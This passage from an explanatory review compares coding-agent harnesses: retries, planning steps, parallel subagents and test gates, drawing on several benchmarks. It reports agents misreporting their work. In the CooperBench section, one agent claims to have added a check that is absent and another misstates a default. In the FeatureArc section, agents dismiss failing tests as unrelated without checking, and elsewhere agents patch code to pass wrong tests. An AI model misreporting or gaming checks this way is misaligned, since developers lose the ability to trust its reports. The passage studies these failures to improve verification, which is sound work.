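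SE-Agent gives some indication of how much further attempts help on real bugs. After each round, a second agent summarises what went wrong, and the next round starts with that summary. It fixed 47.3% of the SWE-bench Lite bugs in the first round, 53.0% in the second and 53.7% in the third. The pass@k formula doesn't apply here because the rounds aren't independent attempts with a selector choosing among them. The three rounds cost $106.91 in total and the last one fixed 161 bugs, while SWE-agent fixed 159 in a single run for $42.16.

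SE-Agent's retries made its programs worse on the application-writing task. Its quality score fell from 0.46 in the first round to 0.22 and then 0.15, mainly because far fewer of the programs ran. A harness that tried to start each version and kept the last one that worked would have avoided most of this decline.

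## When does a separate planning step help?

A separate planning step clearly raises the number of solved tasks when the coding model is so weak that it often stops before changing any code, or when a much stronger model writes the plan. For a capable model that plans its own work, the main benefit so far is lower cost.

"Planning" can mean three different arrangements. The coding agent can write its own list of steps at the start and update it as it works. Another agent can write the plan and hand it to the coding agent. Or a person can approve a specification, a description of what the software should do, before an agent writes any code.

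In the billing example, a solo agent might still have remembered the refunds that the planner left out. But if nobody has decided which customer gets the leftover cent of a refund, only a person can make that decision.

### Plans that an agent keeps for itself

Fan and colleagues switched planning on and off in an otherwise unchanged harness. With planning on, the model has a tool for writing and updating a plan, a reminder asks for one on the first turn, and the harness shows the model the current version on every later turn. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost of a SWE-bench task, with a window of 128,000 tokens:

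| Model | SWE-bench Verified, no plan | With plan | Cost, no plan | With plan | Terminal-Bench 2.1, no plan | With plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% | 25.2% | $0.02 | $0.09 | 9.0% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% | 44.0% | $0.25 | $0.34 | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% | 65.8% | $3.31 | $2.33 | 46.1% | 44.9% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 69.0% | 68.6% | $4.65 | $3.14 | 39.3% | 37.1% |

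The weakest model nearly doubled its score on SWE-bench, the only significant change in success in the table. The two strongest models scored 2.0 and 0.4 points lower on SWE-bench but cost about 30% less. Each setting ran only once per task, so random variation could mask a real change of a few points.

According to the run records, the weak model's gain came from working longer and making edits in more of its runs. Without a plan, the median Nemotron-3 30B run on SWE-bench ended after 5 turns, and 68.6% of runs ended without an edit. With a plan, the median rose to 40 turns, and the share of runs without an edit fell to 27.8%.

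A run without an edit cannot fix a bug, so the increase in runs with edits may explain the whole gain. Of the runs that made an edit, about 43% succeeded without a plan (13.6 out of 31.4) and about 35% with one (25.2 out of 72.2). The additional attempts may have been on harder bugs, but there is no sign that planning made the edits better. If the gain came only from more runs making edits, a simpler rule might achieve much the same, such as having the harness keep a run going until a file has changed. Fan and colleagues did not test such a rule.

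Planning shortened the median run of the two strongest models, from 108 turns to 74 for one and from 68 to 53 for the other. Most of the turns saved were checks that the models would otherwise have made after editing. Success rates hardly changed, so those checks were mostly redundant, though the small drops in success are also consistent with a few of them having mattered. Planning did not help the 120B model on SWE-bench, where its costs went up and more of its runs ended without an edit.

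Other parts of the harness helped more than planning did. On SWE-bench, planning raised the 30B model's score by 11.6 points, while giving it ready-made tools instead of a bare command line raised it by 15.0. Trimming the history when the context window was small produced an average gain of 35.7 points.

Even the best of these models solved fewer than 70% of the SWE-bench tasks, so the results may not carry over to stronger ones. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks that build on earlier work, compares "plan first" and "just solve" prompts for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Neither prompt was consistently better.

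With planning switched off, the system prompt in Fan and colleagues' harness still included instructions to explore the project, read files before editing them and run tests. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) removed this kind of general guidance from the harness SWE-agent, which they ran with four models on 497 SWE-bench Verified tasks. SWE-agent's prompt normally has instructions to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch.

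Deleting these four steps lowered success for all four models. The drop was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which mostly followed a similar routine anyway, and large for DeepSeek-R1. Repeating the steps every five turns raised success. An incomplete plan generally lowered success more than no plan did, though DeepSeek-R1's drop was partly due to it often writing tool calls in the wrong format when the reproduction step was missing.

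Liu and colleagues also found, for each model, between 4 and 16 tasks that it solved reliably only without the full plan. In the cases they inspected, the model had followed the instruction to reproduce the bug but wrote a wrong test, then kept changing its patch to pass that test.

### Plans that another agent hands over

Lyu and colleagues tested how fragile this handover is by rewording tasks that a multi-agent system had already solved. GPT-4o rephrased a sentence, added one, split one in two or merged two, while keeping the meaning. The researchers then ran the system ten times on each new wording and counted the task as lost if all ten runs failed. If any run passed, they further reworded versions that had lowered the pass rate or changed the plan.

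Across three systems, three models and four sets of problems, rewording made the systems fail between 7.9% and 83.3% of the tasks they had previously solved. These are worst cases from a search designed to find failures, so an ordinary change of wording would do much less harm. The highest figure is based on only about 25 solved problems. No single agent went through the same search, so the experiment cannot show that teams are more fragile.

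In one failure, the task was to "remove duplicates" from a list, meaning that any number occurring more than once should be removed entirely. The planner repeated the phrase without explaining it, and the coder kept one copy of each number. In a sample of 150 failures, 75.3% involved a sound plan that the coder implemented wrongly, and only 15.3% involved a plan with faulty logic.

Lyu and colleagues' repair adds a monitor agent between the planner and the coder. The monitor spells out the concepts, conditions and edge cases in the plan, then checks the code against the plan. The repair also spreads the system's ten attempts over three wordings of the task. With both changes, the system solved 40.0% to 88.9% of the lost tasks, and its running time on HumanEval with GPT-3.5 rose by about a quarter.

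Some of this success was probably easy to achieve, because the search had selected wordings that happened to defeat the system, and almost any new wording would have a good chance of working. But the monitor also helped without the rewording, especially in MetaGPT, whose plans tend to be abstract.

The gain from a strong planner can outweigh what is lost in the handover. Four experiments compared a coder working alone with the same coder following a plan. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) and *PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, 2026) both used Qwen3-Coder 30B as the coder. *Review Beats Planning* (Miller, 2026) used a smaller model on short Python functions, and *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (Liu, 2026; a different Liu) used GPT-5 mini on real bugs.

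| Experiment | Planner | Benchmark | Coder alone | With plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thangarajah and colleagues | Same model as coder | SWE-bench Verified | 42.8% | 48.2% |
| | Qwen3-Coder 480B | SWE-bench Verified | 42.8% | 49.2% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 42.8% | 57.8% |
| Patel and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | SWE-bench Verified | 50.2% | 65.0% |
| Miller | Qwen3-32B | HumanEval+ | 78.0% | 75.6% |
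| Liu | Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also reviews | 200 tasks from SWE-bench Lite | 51% | 62% |
| | Same model as coder, which also reviews | 50 of those tasks | 44% | 42% |

The gains of 11 to 15 points all come from planners much stronger than the coder. When one model does both jobs, the benefit is small or absent, which fits the 2.4-point gain from a planner in TeamBench. The largest same-model gain is the 5.4 points in the first row, but the planner there could spend up to 500 extra turns exploring the project before the coder's 100 turns. In two other harnesses, planning by the same model added 1.4 and 1.8 points.

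Patel and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence that the planner's strength is what matters. Their harness stops the coder just before its first edit to the project's source code, typically 60% of the way through a run. The planner reads what the coder has found so far and writes a single plan. The coder then continues with its full history, so it does not need the plan to repeat facts it has already seen. The planner cost about 5 cents per task.

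The researchers also resumed 223 failed runs from a point shortly before the first edit, under different conditions. Continuing without a plan fixed 4.0% of the failures, and a plan from the coder's own model fixed 5.4%. Plans from Gemini 3.8 Flash fixed 13.9%, and plans from GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 35.4%. A poor planner could also do harm. Of 178 tasks that the coder had originally solved, 10 failed when resumed without a plan, and 26 failed when resumed with plans from Qwen3-30B-Thinking.

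Miller's planner did not help, even though it was larger than the coder. Miller then had the coder write first, the larger model review the code, and the coder fix the problems the larger model found. This solved 87.8% of HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests, and 90.2% when the coder could also retry after failing the examples in the task description. On MBPP+, whose task descriptions are much shorter, review raised the score only from 67.5% to 69.8%.

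Miller concludes that planning hurts, but the loss is four problems out of 164, too few to be significant on the McNemar test (p ≥ 0.125). The most common error was also trivial. In 7 of the 15 cases Miller examined where adding a plan made a correct solution wrong, the plan included a library function that the coder did not import. Running the code would usually reveal this at once. The review set-up gave the coder a list of allowed imports, which may have prevented the same mistake.

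Liu found the opposite ranking on real repositories. Review alone raised GPT-5 mini from 51% to 53%, while the full pipeline with exploration, planning and review reached 62%. A plausible reason is that the agent has to find the right place to edit in a large project, which isn't necessary for a short function.

How much freedom the coder had to depart from its instructions also made a big difference. On 50 tasks, the pipeline solved 52% when the coder had to follow instructions exactly, 54% when it was always free to depart from them, and 64% when it had freedom on the first attempt and strict corrections afterwards. Some of the pipeline's lead over review alone may therefore come from well-tuned prompts.

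A developer with access to the stronger model could also have it do the whole job. Only Miller and Liu tested this. Qwen3-32B alone solved 84.1% of HumanEval+, while the coder using Qwen's plans solved 75.6%. Sonnet 4.6 alone solved 60% of Liu's tasks and the pipeline solved 62%, again a difference of four tasks. So there is no good evidence that a strong planner with a weak coder writes more correct code than the strong model alone. The pipeline may still save money. Liu estimates that it used about 6,600 tokens of the expensive model per task instead of 30,000, plus 60,000 tokens of the cheaper one.

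### Specifications that a person approves

In specification-driven development, the plan is based on an agreed description of what the software should do. In GitHub's Spec Kit, the coding agent drafts this specification from a short request and the developer reviews it. The agent then writes a technical plan and a task list before it writes the code (*Is This Code Mine?*, 2026).

There is a decent argument for involving a person, who may know what the request leaves out. A planner can only guess at that or rearrange what the request already says. One of Miller's experiments fits this view. The larger model added examples, types and edge cases to the brief MBPP+ descriptions before reviewing the code, and the score stayed at 69.8%. The extra text apparently contained little the reviewer could not already infer.

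There is very little controlled evidence on whether human approval leads to more correct code. A good trial would give the same agent the same tasks with and without an approved specification, and would let people in the control group spend as much time on something else, such as reading the finished diff, as the others spend on approval. We have not found such a trial.

Most existing studies do not test whether a separate planning step makes code more correct. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* that the evidence on how developers use spec-driven development comes largely from companies that sell the tools. Their own study, based on Reddit discussions, 21 interviews and 266 active repositories, describes how people work but does not measure how often the code is correct. They found that technical detail in a specification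 may help the agent but also makes the document go out of date sooner.

*Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) reports an experiment with 128 runs on 32 features. It tested extra steps that check the specification and plan against the repository. These steps raised a quality score given by a language model by 0.15 points on a 1-to-5 scale. The experiment did not test the value of having a specification. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports a four-month pilot of Spec Kit with 14 engineers in three teams, which was explicitly not a controlled experiment.

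*Spec-Driven Development* (2026) cites controlled studies in which specifications refined by people reduced errors by "up to 50%". That figure is a best case, and it doesn't indicate the average effect or how much time people spent refining the specifications.

Approval can also be little more than a formality. *Is This Code Mine?* found six student projects in which an agent had committed every specification. Among 27 prompts asking an agent to write one, the shortest was "you can write the spec". The students may still have read the results carefully, but a specification that nobody reads only passes a plan from one agent to another. Even in projects that keep their plans on file, the plans' effect on the code is unknown. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) calls this the most pressing open question and proposes comparing how often developers later revert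 changes made with and without a plan.

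## Do subagents working in parallel help?

When several subagents write overlapping parts of one codebase at the same time, they solve far fewer tasks than one agent working alone. Better coordination can raise them to about the solo agent's level. Subagents that only read are safer because they keep the main agent's history short, though there is little evidence on how much this improves the code. Many agents writing in parallel have built some very large projects, but these projects had no solo agent on the same budget for comparison.

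### What a subagent receives and returns

A subagent's history starts with only standing instructions and a brief that its parent wrote. When the subagent finishes, its final message enters the parent's history as the result of a single tool call.

In the billing example, the parent might use a subagent to find which files call the splitting function. The subagent could read 40,000 tokens of code and return three file names. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* recommends this kind of delegation when a subtask produces more than about 1,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the main task, and the information to extract is clear in advance. That last condition is often hard to meet, because the parent's instructions will omit refunds if it has not identified them as relevant.

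Anthropic's multi-agent systems also typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, because agents duplicate context, exchange messages and summarise results for each other. Running subagents in parallel often doesn't save time, because total computation grows so much. Anthropic says the main benefit is thoroughness, especially in searches. It reports substantially better accuracy for parallel search but gives no figures, and it reports no such gain for coding.

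Reading is easier to divide among subagents than writing. If two subagents disagree about where a bug is, the parent agent can check before anyone changes the code, but if they have already built on different assumptions, somebody has to find the mismatch and rewrite one of the parts. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* makes the same distinction, arguing that conflicting edits usually do far more damage than conflicting findings.

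### Two sensible choices that clash

Suppose that the shop wants to fix the leftover cent in both charges and refunds, and the parent gives each job to a different subagent. One edits the charging file and decides that the first customer pays the extra cent. The other edits the refund file and decides that the last customer receives it. Either rule is fine by itself. When three customers cancel a 10.00-euro order, this happens:

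| | First customer | Second customer | Third customer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charged | 3.34 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 10.00 |
| Refunded | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.34 | 10.00 |
| Customer's balance | −0.01 | 0.00 | +0.01 | 0.00 |

Git, the program most projects use to combine changes, does not detect this. It compares each subagent's version with the common starting point and reports a conflict only where both changed the same block of lines. Here the subagents changed different files, so Git reports no conflict. Their tests also pass on the merged code, because each test only checks that the shares add up to 10.00. A test that charged and then refunded the same order would fail, but neither subagent had a reason to write one. A solo agent doing both jobs would have its rule for charges in its history when it got to refunds.

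Similar mistakes happen in real code. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that extended the same function in Jinja, a Python template engine. The function groups items by an attribute, such as users by city. One agent added an option to make the grouping case-sensitive, which was supposed to be off by default. The other added an option to reverse the order.

The agents exchanged ten messages, totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit. To avoid a merge conflict, the second agent included the first agent's option in its own patch. However, it wrongly reported that the option was on by default, and neither agent noticed.

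In another case, one agent rewrote a class in the same region where its partner had added functions. The merge produced no conflicts, but the functions were missing from the merged code.

### Cognition's argument against multi-agent systems

Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, put this problem at the centre of a June 2025 essay called *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. Its author, the company's co-founder Walden Yan, went through the argument in an interview for jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025). It has five steps:

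1. A subagent knows only what its parent tells it. If two subagents build parts of a clone of the game Flappy Bird, one may draw a background that looks like Super Mario while the other draws a bird from a different game.
2. Subagents should therefore see everything the main agent saw and did, including the files it read and the answers it got from the user.
3. Even this is not enough if they work at the same time. Every edit involves small decisions about style, interfaces and edge cases, and a subagent cannot see the decisions that the others are making.
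4. Agents that write should therefore work one after another, each with full knowledge of what came before.
5. On long tasks, the shared history will eventually overflow the context window, so another model may have to compress it. Cognition trained one for this purpose.

The third step is the strongest. The two billing subagents could have started with identical histories and still put the leftover cent in different places. But the argument only applies to decisions that haven't been made when the work is divided. If the parent had told both subagents that the first customer always gets the leftover cent, they could have worked in parallel without this clash.

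Kellogg (2025) replies in *The Case Against Multi-Agents* that Cognition's own solution has more than one agent, because a model that compresses the history for another model is itself a second agent. That is fair, but the second agent doesn't edit code, so it can't make the conflicting edits that Yan is worried about.

*You Should Build Multi-Agents*, by the competitor Cosine, calls the Flappy Bird example a straw man. In Cosine's system, an orchestrator agent tracks the overall picture and keeps the subagents aligned. This deals with the first step and with any decision the orchestrator foresees, but it doesn't help much with decisions that come up only during coding.

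Cognition has since changed its position, though by less than it first seems. Its *Devin can now Manage Devins* (March 2026) announced that Devin could split a large task among several other Devins, each in its own virtual machine. A coordinator assigns the pieces, resolves conflicts and compiles the results.

In April, Yan published a follow-up, which ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) summarises. Yan now thinks multi-agent systems work if "writes stay single-threaded" and the extra agents contribute intelligence, for example by reviewing code or advising a weaker model. Yan still rejects networks of agents that negotiate freely, calling them "mostly a distraction".

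Managed Devins do edit code in parallel, so the rule presumably applies within each piece of work. The tasks Cognition suggests for them involve few open decisions. They include testing every page of an application, checking each package for vulnerabilities, and replacing one icon library with another by following a shared instruction. According to ZenML, Cognition has not yet worked out how one agent's discovery should change what the others are doing. All of this comes from experience with a product, and Cognition does not report a controlled comparison with a solo Devin.

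### One agent or two on the same pair of features

CooperBench provides the controlled comparison, with 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each task has two features that can coexist but often require changes to the same code. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines.

In the paired condition, each agent gets one feature and its own container. The agents can message each other at any time but can't see each other's files. Once both have finished, a script merges their patches, with a small model to fix trivial conflicts such as formatting, and runs hidden tests for both features. In the solo condition, one agent writes both. The table shows how many tasks each solved:

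| Model | Solo agent | Pair | Pair as a share of solo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 | 183 | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 168 | 55% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 | 91 | 39% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 141 | 87 | 62% |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 41 | 30 | 73% |

Across the five models, pairs solved 46% fewer tasks than solo agents, though the paper's abstract gives the figure as 30%. A lack of computation does not explain the difference. Each agent could take up to 100 actions, so a pair could take up to twice as many as a solo agent, and Khatua and colleagues saw no improvement from a higher limit.

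Letting the agents message each other didn't help either. Pairs solved 17.1% of tasks on average when they could communicate and 17.6% when they could not, even though some models spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. Communication did reduce merge conflicts, which occurred in 29.4% of runs in which an agent shared a plan in its first message and in 51.5% of the others. But agents can agree on who edits which lines without agreeing on what the code should do, as in the Jinja case.

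Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed runs and sorted them by cause:

- In 42%, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but its partner carried on as if that code would not exist.
- In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. For example, one agent promised to add a check at certain lines and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner had no way to verify the report.
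- In 26%, communication itself broke down, for example because a question got no answer.

All 50 failed runs are attributed to coordination failures, but GPT-5 working alone also failed about half the tasks, so some of the paired runs would probably have failed even without a coordination problem.

In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. The paper doesn't say explicitly whether each extra agent added another feature that had to pass. If it did, success would fall even if coordination got no harder. Assuming the features are independent, a 68.6% success rate on two implies about 83% on each, which would give 57% on three and 47% on four. The actual rates were well below that, so coordination probably did get harder.

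These are difficult conditions for parallel work. In 77.3% of the tasks, even the reference solutions for the two features conflict, and few developers would split such small, entangled changes between two people. The agents also never see the merged code, so they cannot repair it. A practical harness would run the tests after merging and send any failures back to an agent.

Cemri and colleagues had catalogued failures like these before CooperBench, identifying 14 failure modes in 2025. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they drew on more than 1,600 run records from seven multi-agent frameworks, including ChatDev, and grouped the failures into flawed system design, misalignment between agents and poor verification. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists most of the modes, such as ignoring another agent's input, withholding information, repeating a step and stopping too early.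 Solo agents can also repeat steps or stop too early, so this catalogue can't show whether teams fail more often.

### Can better coordination close the gap?

A stronger model has not by itself removed the penalty for working in pairs. *Relic* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model than those in the original study, on 47 CooperBench tasks. A solo agent solved 26 and an ordinary pair solved 13, again about half as many. The Relic system, which also gives each of two agents one feature but coordinates them differently, solved 28. Its two-task lead over the solo agent could easily be chance, but it made up the ordinary pair's entire shortfall.

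Relic solved 79.1% of the tasks in the full benchmark, excluding 183 broken ones. The best published results were 74.4% for a team with a lead agent and 59.1% for a pair without one. These results may come from different models, so coordination may explain only part of the differences.

Agents can also take turns. In a pilot from June, *CooperAgents* (2026), the second agent started from the first agent's finished code. With GPT-5.5 on ten pairs of features and one run each, a solo agent solved three pairs and two agents in sequence solved five. This is weak evidence, because a difference of one or two pairs is within the noise. One variant in the pilot solved six of these ten pairs but only eight of 20 in a larger run.

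The pilot is more useful for showing why parallel work is hard to divide. A planner gave each agent its own region of the code, but 12 of 14 merges still produced conflicts. To avoid conflicts, the planner would have had to know which lines each feature would need before anyone wrote it. Features also tend to need small changes in shared places, such as the imports at the top of a file, where two agents may both make edits.

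To get around this, *Claim Plane* (2026) proposes that agents declare the changes they intend to make and update those declarations as they work. The harness can then check whether two sets of changes are compatible. When the paper appeared, its main experiment, on 30 CooperBench pairs, was only planned.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations on six benchmarks, with standardised tools, prompts and computation. It finds that teams do well or badly depending on whether their form of coordination suits the task. This is consistent with the CooperBench results, but its averages pool all six benchmarks, so they are not evidence about coding in particular.

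### Large projects built in parallel

The best-known program built by agents working in parallel is a C compiler, which translates C code into processor instructions. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents wrote it from scratch, producing 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions for $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux 6.9 kernel for three types of processor.

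The coordination was simple. The agents all ran Claude Opus 4.6 and worked on a shared repository without a person directing them, according to InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026). gu-log's *Anthropic Sent 16 Claudes to Build a C Compiler* (2026) adds that each of the 16 ran in its own container, driven by a basic command-line loop.

The project relied heavily on tests to keep the agents on track. *Building a C Compiler with a Team of Parallel Claudes* (2026), a set of notes on the project, concludes that the approach works only if the task verifier and the system that automatically builds and tests each change are nearly perfect.

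A compiler is unusually well suited to parallel work by agents. Developers can test it on large amounts of existing C code, and a failure to build Linux is obvious. This gives the agents an outside check on their combined code, which the CooperBench pairs did not have. A shop's billing code has no such check unless somebody writes the tests.

The project does not show that 16 agents were better than one, because Carlini reports no run of a single agent with the same task and budget. The model also accounts for some of the result. *Building a c compiler with a team of parallel claudes* (skybrian, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, while Opus 4.5 could produce one that passed large test suites.

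Other companies have tried similar projects. Willison (2026) calls the compiler Anthropic's version of FastRender, a project by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Willison also describes an official Amazon emulator for testing software against local copies of Amazon's cloud services. A large swarm of agents built it in three weeks, with 29,684 commits (saved sets of changes). Neither project was a controlled experiment, and the number of commits doesn't measure how many were correct.

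Adding agents can also increase token use. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents that built applications together. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, but eight is not necessarily the best team size, because total token use kept rising as the team grew and tokens per agent does not measure correctness.

Parallel agents have a clearer advantage in speed when their tasks are separate. In the CooperAgents pilot, two agents that edited different files finished in 4.1 seconds instead of 8.0. With the same approach on 30 CooperBench pairs, the agents' changes conflicted every time, and the harness fell back to running the agents in sequence.

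## Which checks keep wrong code out?

The most reliable checks take their expected results from outside the agent, for example from tests that developers wrote earlier or from a person who tries the feature. Passing the agent's own tests is only weak evidence that the code is correct, and so far the same is true of a favorable review by another model.

| Source of the verdict | What it can detect | What it misses |
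|---|---|---|
| Compiler, type checker or linter | Code that cannot run, missing names, mismatched types, style errors | Code that runs and gives the wrong result |
| The project's existing tests | Regressions in behaviour that somebody has tested | New behaviour and anything untested |
| Tests the agent wrote | Crashes and slips in carrying out its own intentions | Its misunderstandings of the task |
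| Another model's judgement | In principle, any departure from the request | Varies by model, often most mistakes |
| Tests or use by someone outside | Whatever that person checks, including a misread request | Whatever that person does not check |

In the billing example, the code that breaks refunds passes the type checker and the old invoice tests. It also passes the coder's tests, which don't include a refund. The first person to cancel an order would see the problem immediately.

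### How much a gate improves the code that passes

Suppose an agent submits 1,000 changes and 800 are correct. A gate that rejects 10% of correct code passes 720 of the correct changes. If it also accepts half of the wrong code, 100 wrong changes get through, so 720 of the 820 accepted changes (88%) are correct. If it accepts only 5% of the wrong code, 10 wrong changes get through, and 99% of the accepted changes are correct.

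In general, with p for the agent's success rate, a for the false-accept rate and r for the false-reject rate:

share of accepted code that is correct = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a]

The same formula is easier to use as odds, because a gate multiplies the odds that code is correct by (1 − r)/a. The lax gate above multiplies them by 1.8 and the strict one by 18. A gate that accepts wrong code as readily as correct code multiplies them by 1, so it adds cost without improving them. The lax gate is realistic, since TeamBench's verifiers accepted 49.4% of wrong submissions.

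Retries make the harness more likely to end up with accepted code, but in this simple model they don't make the accepted code more likely to be correct. If attempts are independent, the chance of getting correct, accepted code rises from 72% after one attempt to at most 88% with the lax gate and 99% with the strict one.

Real attempts are not independent, because a rejection is a sign that the task is hard. Suppose the agent always solves three quarters of its tasks and has a 20% chance per attempt of solving each of the rest. Its average is still 80%, but with unlimited retries, 83% of the accepted code is now correct under the lax gate and 95% under the strict one. On a task the agent cannot solve, each retry only gives wrong code another chance to get through.

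Gates also accept some of the same wrong code. If two gates each accepted half of the wrong code and their errors were independent, together they would accept a quarter of it. If both accept the same half, for example because neither tests refunds, the second gate catches nothing that the first missed.

### Twenty requests without an outside check

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measured what happens when nobody checks an agent's work before giving it the next request. Its benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. The agent handles each request in a fresh conversation, starting from the code that the previous request left behind. Hidden tests grade every request, but the agent never learns the result. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes all the hidden tests.

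Ten models attempted every chain eight times in mini-SWE-agent. They completed 51% of chains on average, ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. The same models completed about 95% of individual requests when every earlier request in the project had passed its tests.

Most of this contrast comes from compounding. An agent with a 95% chance of succeeding on each of 20 independent requests would succeed on all of them 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The models had no misses or broken tests in 39% of attempts. Their completion rate was higher, at 51%, because they sometimes repaired earlier mistakes.

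Cuadron and Gupta also report that the models completed only 66% to 84% of the requests inside the chains. This is much lower than 95% because a request in a chain passes only if the code also passes the tests from earlier requests, except those that a later change made obsolete. One early mistake can therefore make every later request count as failed until somebody fixes it. Of 55,545 graded requests, 8.6% introduced a new failure, and another 18.3% failed only because of an old one. The 95% figure also slightly overstates the models' performance, since each model had 40 to 64 projects in which it never produced the verified code needed for that test.

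Undetected mistakes do make later work harder. Cuadron and Gupta took requests that followed a mistake and had the same model attempt them again from the developers' own code. The share of requests that failed their own tests was:

| Model | From the developers' code | After the agent's undetected mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% |

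The difference for Fable 5 could be due to chance. Whether the earlier code was correct mattered much more than who wrote it. Agents building on their own verified code scored about one point lower on average than agents building on the developers' code.

Switching from mini-SWE-agent to another single-agent harness did not raise completion. Four models ran 58 of the chains in Codex CLI, the OpenHands SDK and pi. Across the twelve comparisons with mini-SWE-agent, completion either stayed the same or fell by up to 29 points, and five of the drops were significant. None of these harnesses had access to an outside verdict.

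Switching models doesn't provide a fully independent check either. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain of requests, their first mistakes fell on the same request 45% of the time, compared with the 5% expected if the positions were independent.

### Compilers and existing tests

Compilers, type checkers and tests run in milliseconds to seconds, so *Harness engineering for coding agent users* recommends running them on every change, alongside the agent. Model-based checks are slower, cost more and can give a different answer each time.

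*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how many mistakes a compiler could catch. Ten agents built 73 features in stages, each extending its own code in one long session without any test results from outside. The code failed the hidden tests for new behaviour in 1,304 stages. In 18% of those, the tests did not compile against the agent's code, mostly because of interface errors such as missing functions or wrong types.

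An ordinary compiler check would achieve even less than this, because a missing function causes no error until something calls it. But about three quarters of the missing names appeared in the specifications the agent had received, so a script that checks whether every specified name exists would take little work to add.

Existing tests catch a different common mistake, where a change breaks something that used to work. This happened in 44% of the first failures in BOBA-Bench's chains of requests, and what broke was usually a feature the agent had built a few requests earlier. In 38.5% of first failures, the new code passed all the tests for its own request and only older behaviour broke, so a check that tested only the new feature would have accepted the change.

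In one case, GPT-5.6 added three Python decorators, which are markers written above a function, used here to register the function as a command. The next request asked for them to work in combination. In its new conversation, the agent saw that the decorators were only one commit old and decided that it had no earlier behaviour to preserve. It redesigned them, and all 41 of the application's visible tests passed. But two of the decorators no longer registered a command when used alone, although the earlier request had required this.

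A test kept from the earlier request would have exposed this. When Cuadron and Gupta left such tests in the project, success on the next request rose by 4 to 5 points for GPT-5.6 and Fable 5. Part of the gain may have come from the agent learning from the tests which names and conventions to use.

Regressions were much rarer in FeatureArc, occurring in 3.3% of the runs in which the new feature worked. One likely reason is that its agents kept their history between stages. A gate that ran only the last stage's tests would still have let faulty code through, because 69 of the 273 runs that passed those tests failed the tests for the feature as a whole.

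Agents also ignore failing tests. Wang and colleagues found 367 stages that ended with a failing test run. In 321 of them, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its change or predated it, but it had run the same test on the original code in only 23 of those. In a sample of 300 undetected mistakes from BOBA-Bench, at least 43 had shown up in the agent's test output before it submitted. A harness can automatically check whether a failure predates the agent's change by running the test suite before the agent starts, and it can block any change that makes a passing test fail.

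Old tests can also be wrong. In another BOBA-Bench chain, an earlier request had changed an output format, but two visible tests still expected the old one. Fable 5 confirmed that these tests were failing before it started, then changed the code to make them pass, which broke the new format. A project that uses its tests as a gate has to update them whenever a requirement changes.

### Tests that the agent writes

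In BOBA-Bench, agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Submissions that followed a passing test run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. The published shares imply a failure rate of about 9% for submissions without a passing run. In FeatureArc, code passed the hidden tests for new behaviour in 52.7% of stages that ended with a passing test run and in 45.2% of those that ended with a failing one.

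These figures measure how useful a passing test run is for deciding whether to accept code, not whether testing helps the agent. If an agent finds a bug with its own test and fixes it before submitting, it also ends with a passing run, and the comparison doesn't count the test's contribution. Still, agents can do well while writing few tests. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of SWE-bench Verified while writing test files in only 2.4% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's solve rate was 2.6 percentage points higher.

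A final passing run is weak evidence that code is correct because, as in the billing example, code and tests tend to share mistakes. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this with five models on three sets of Python problems. They collected wrong solutions the models had written, kept those whose mistakes were hardest to detect, and had the model that wrote each solution also write tests. A test detected the mistake if it failed on the wrong code and passed on the reference solution.

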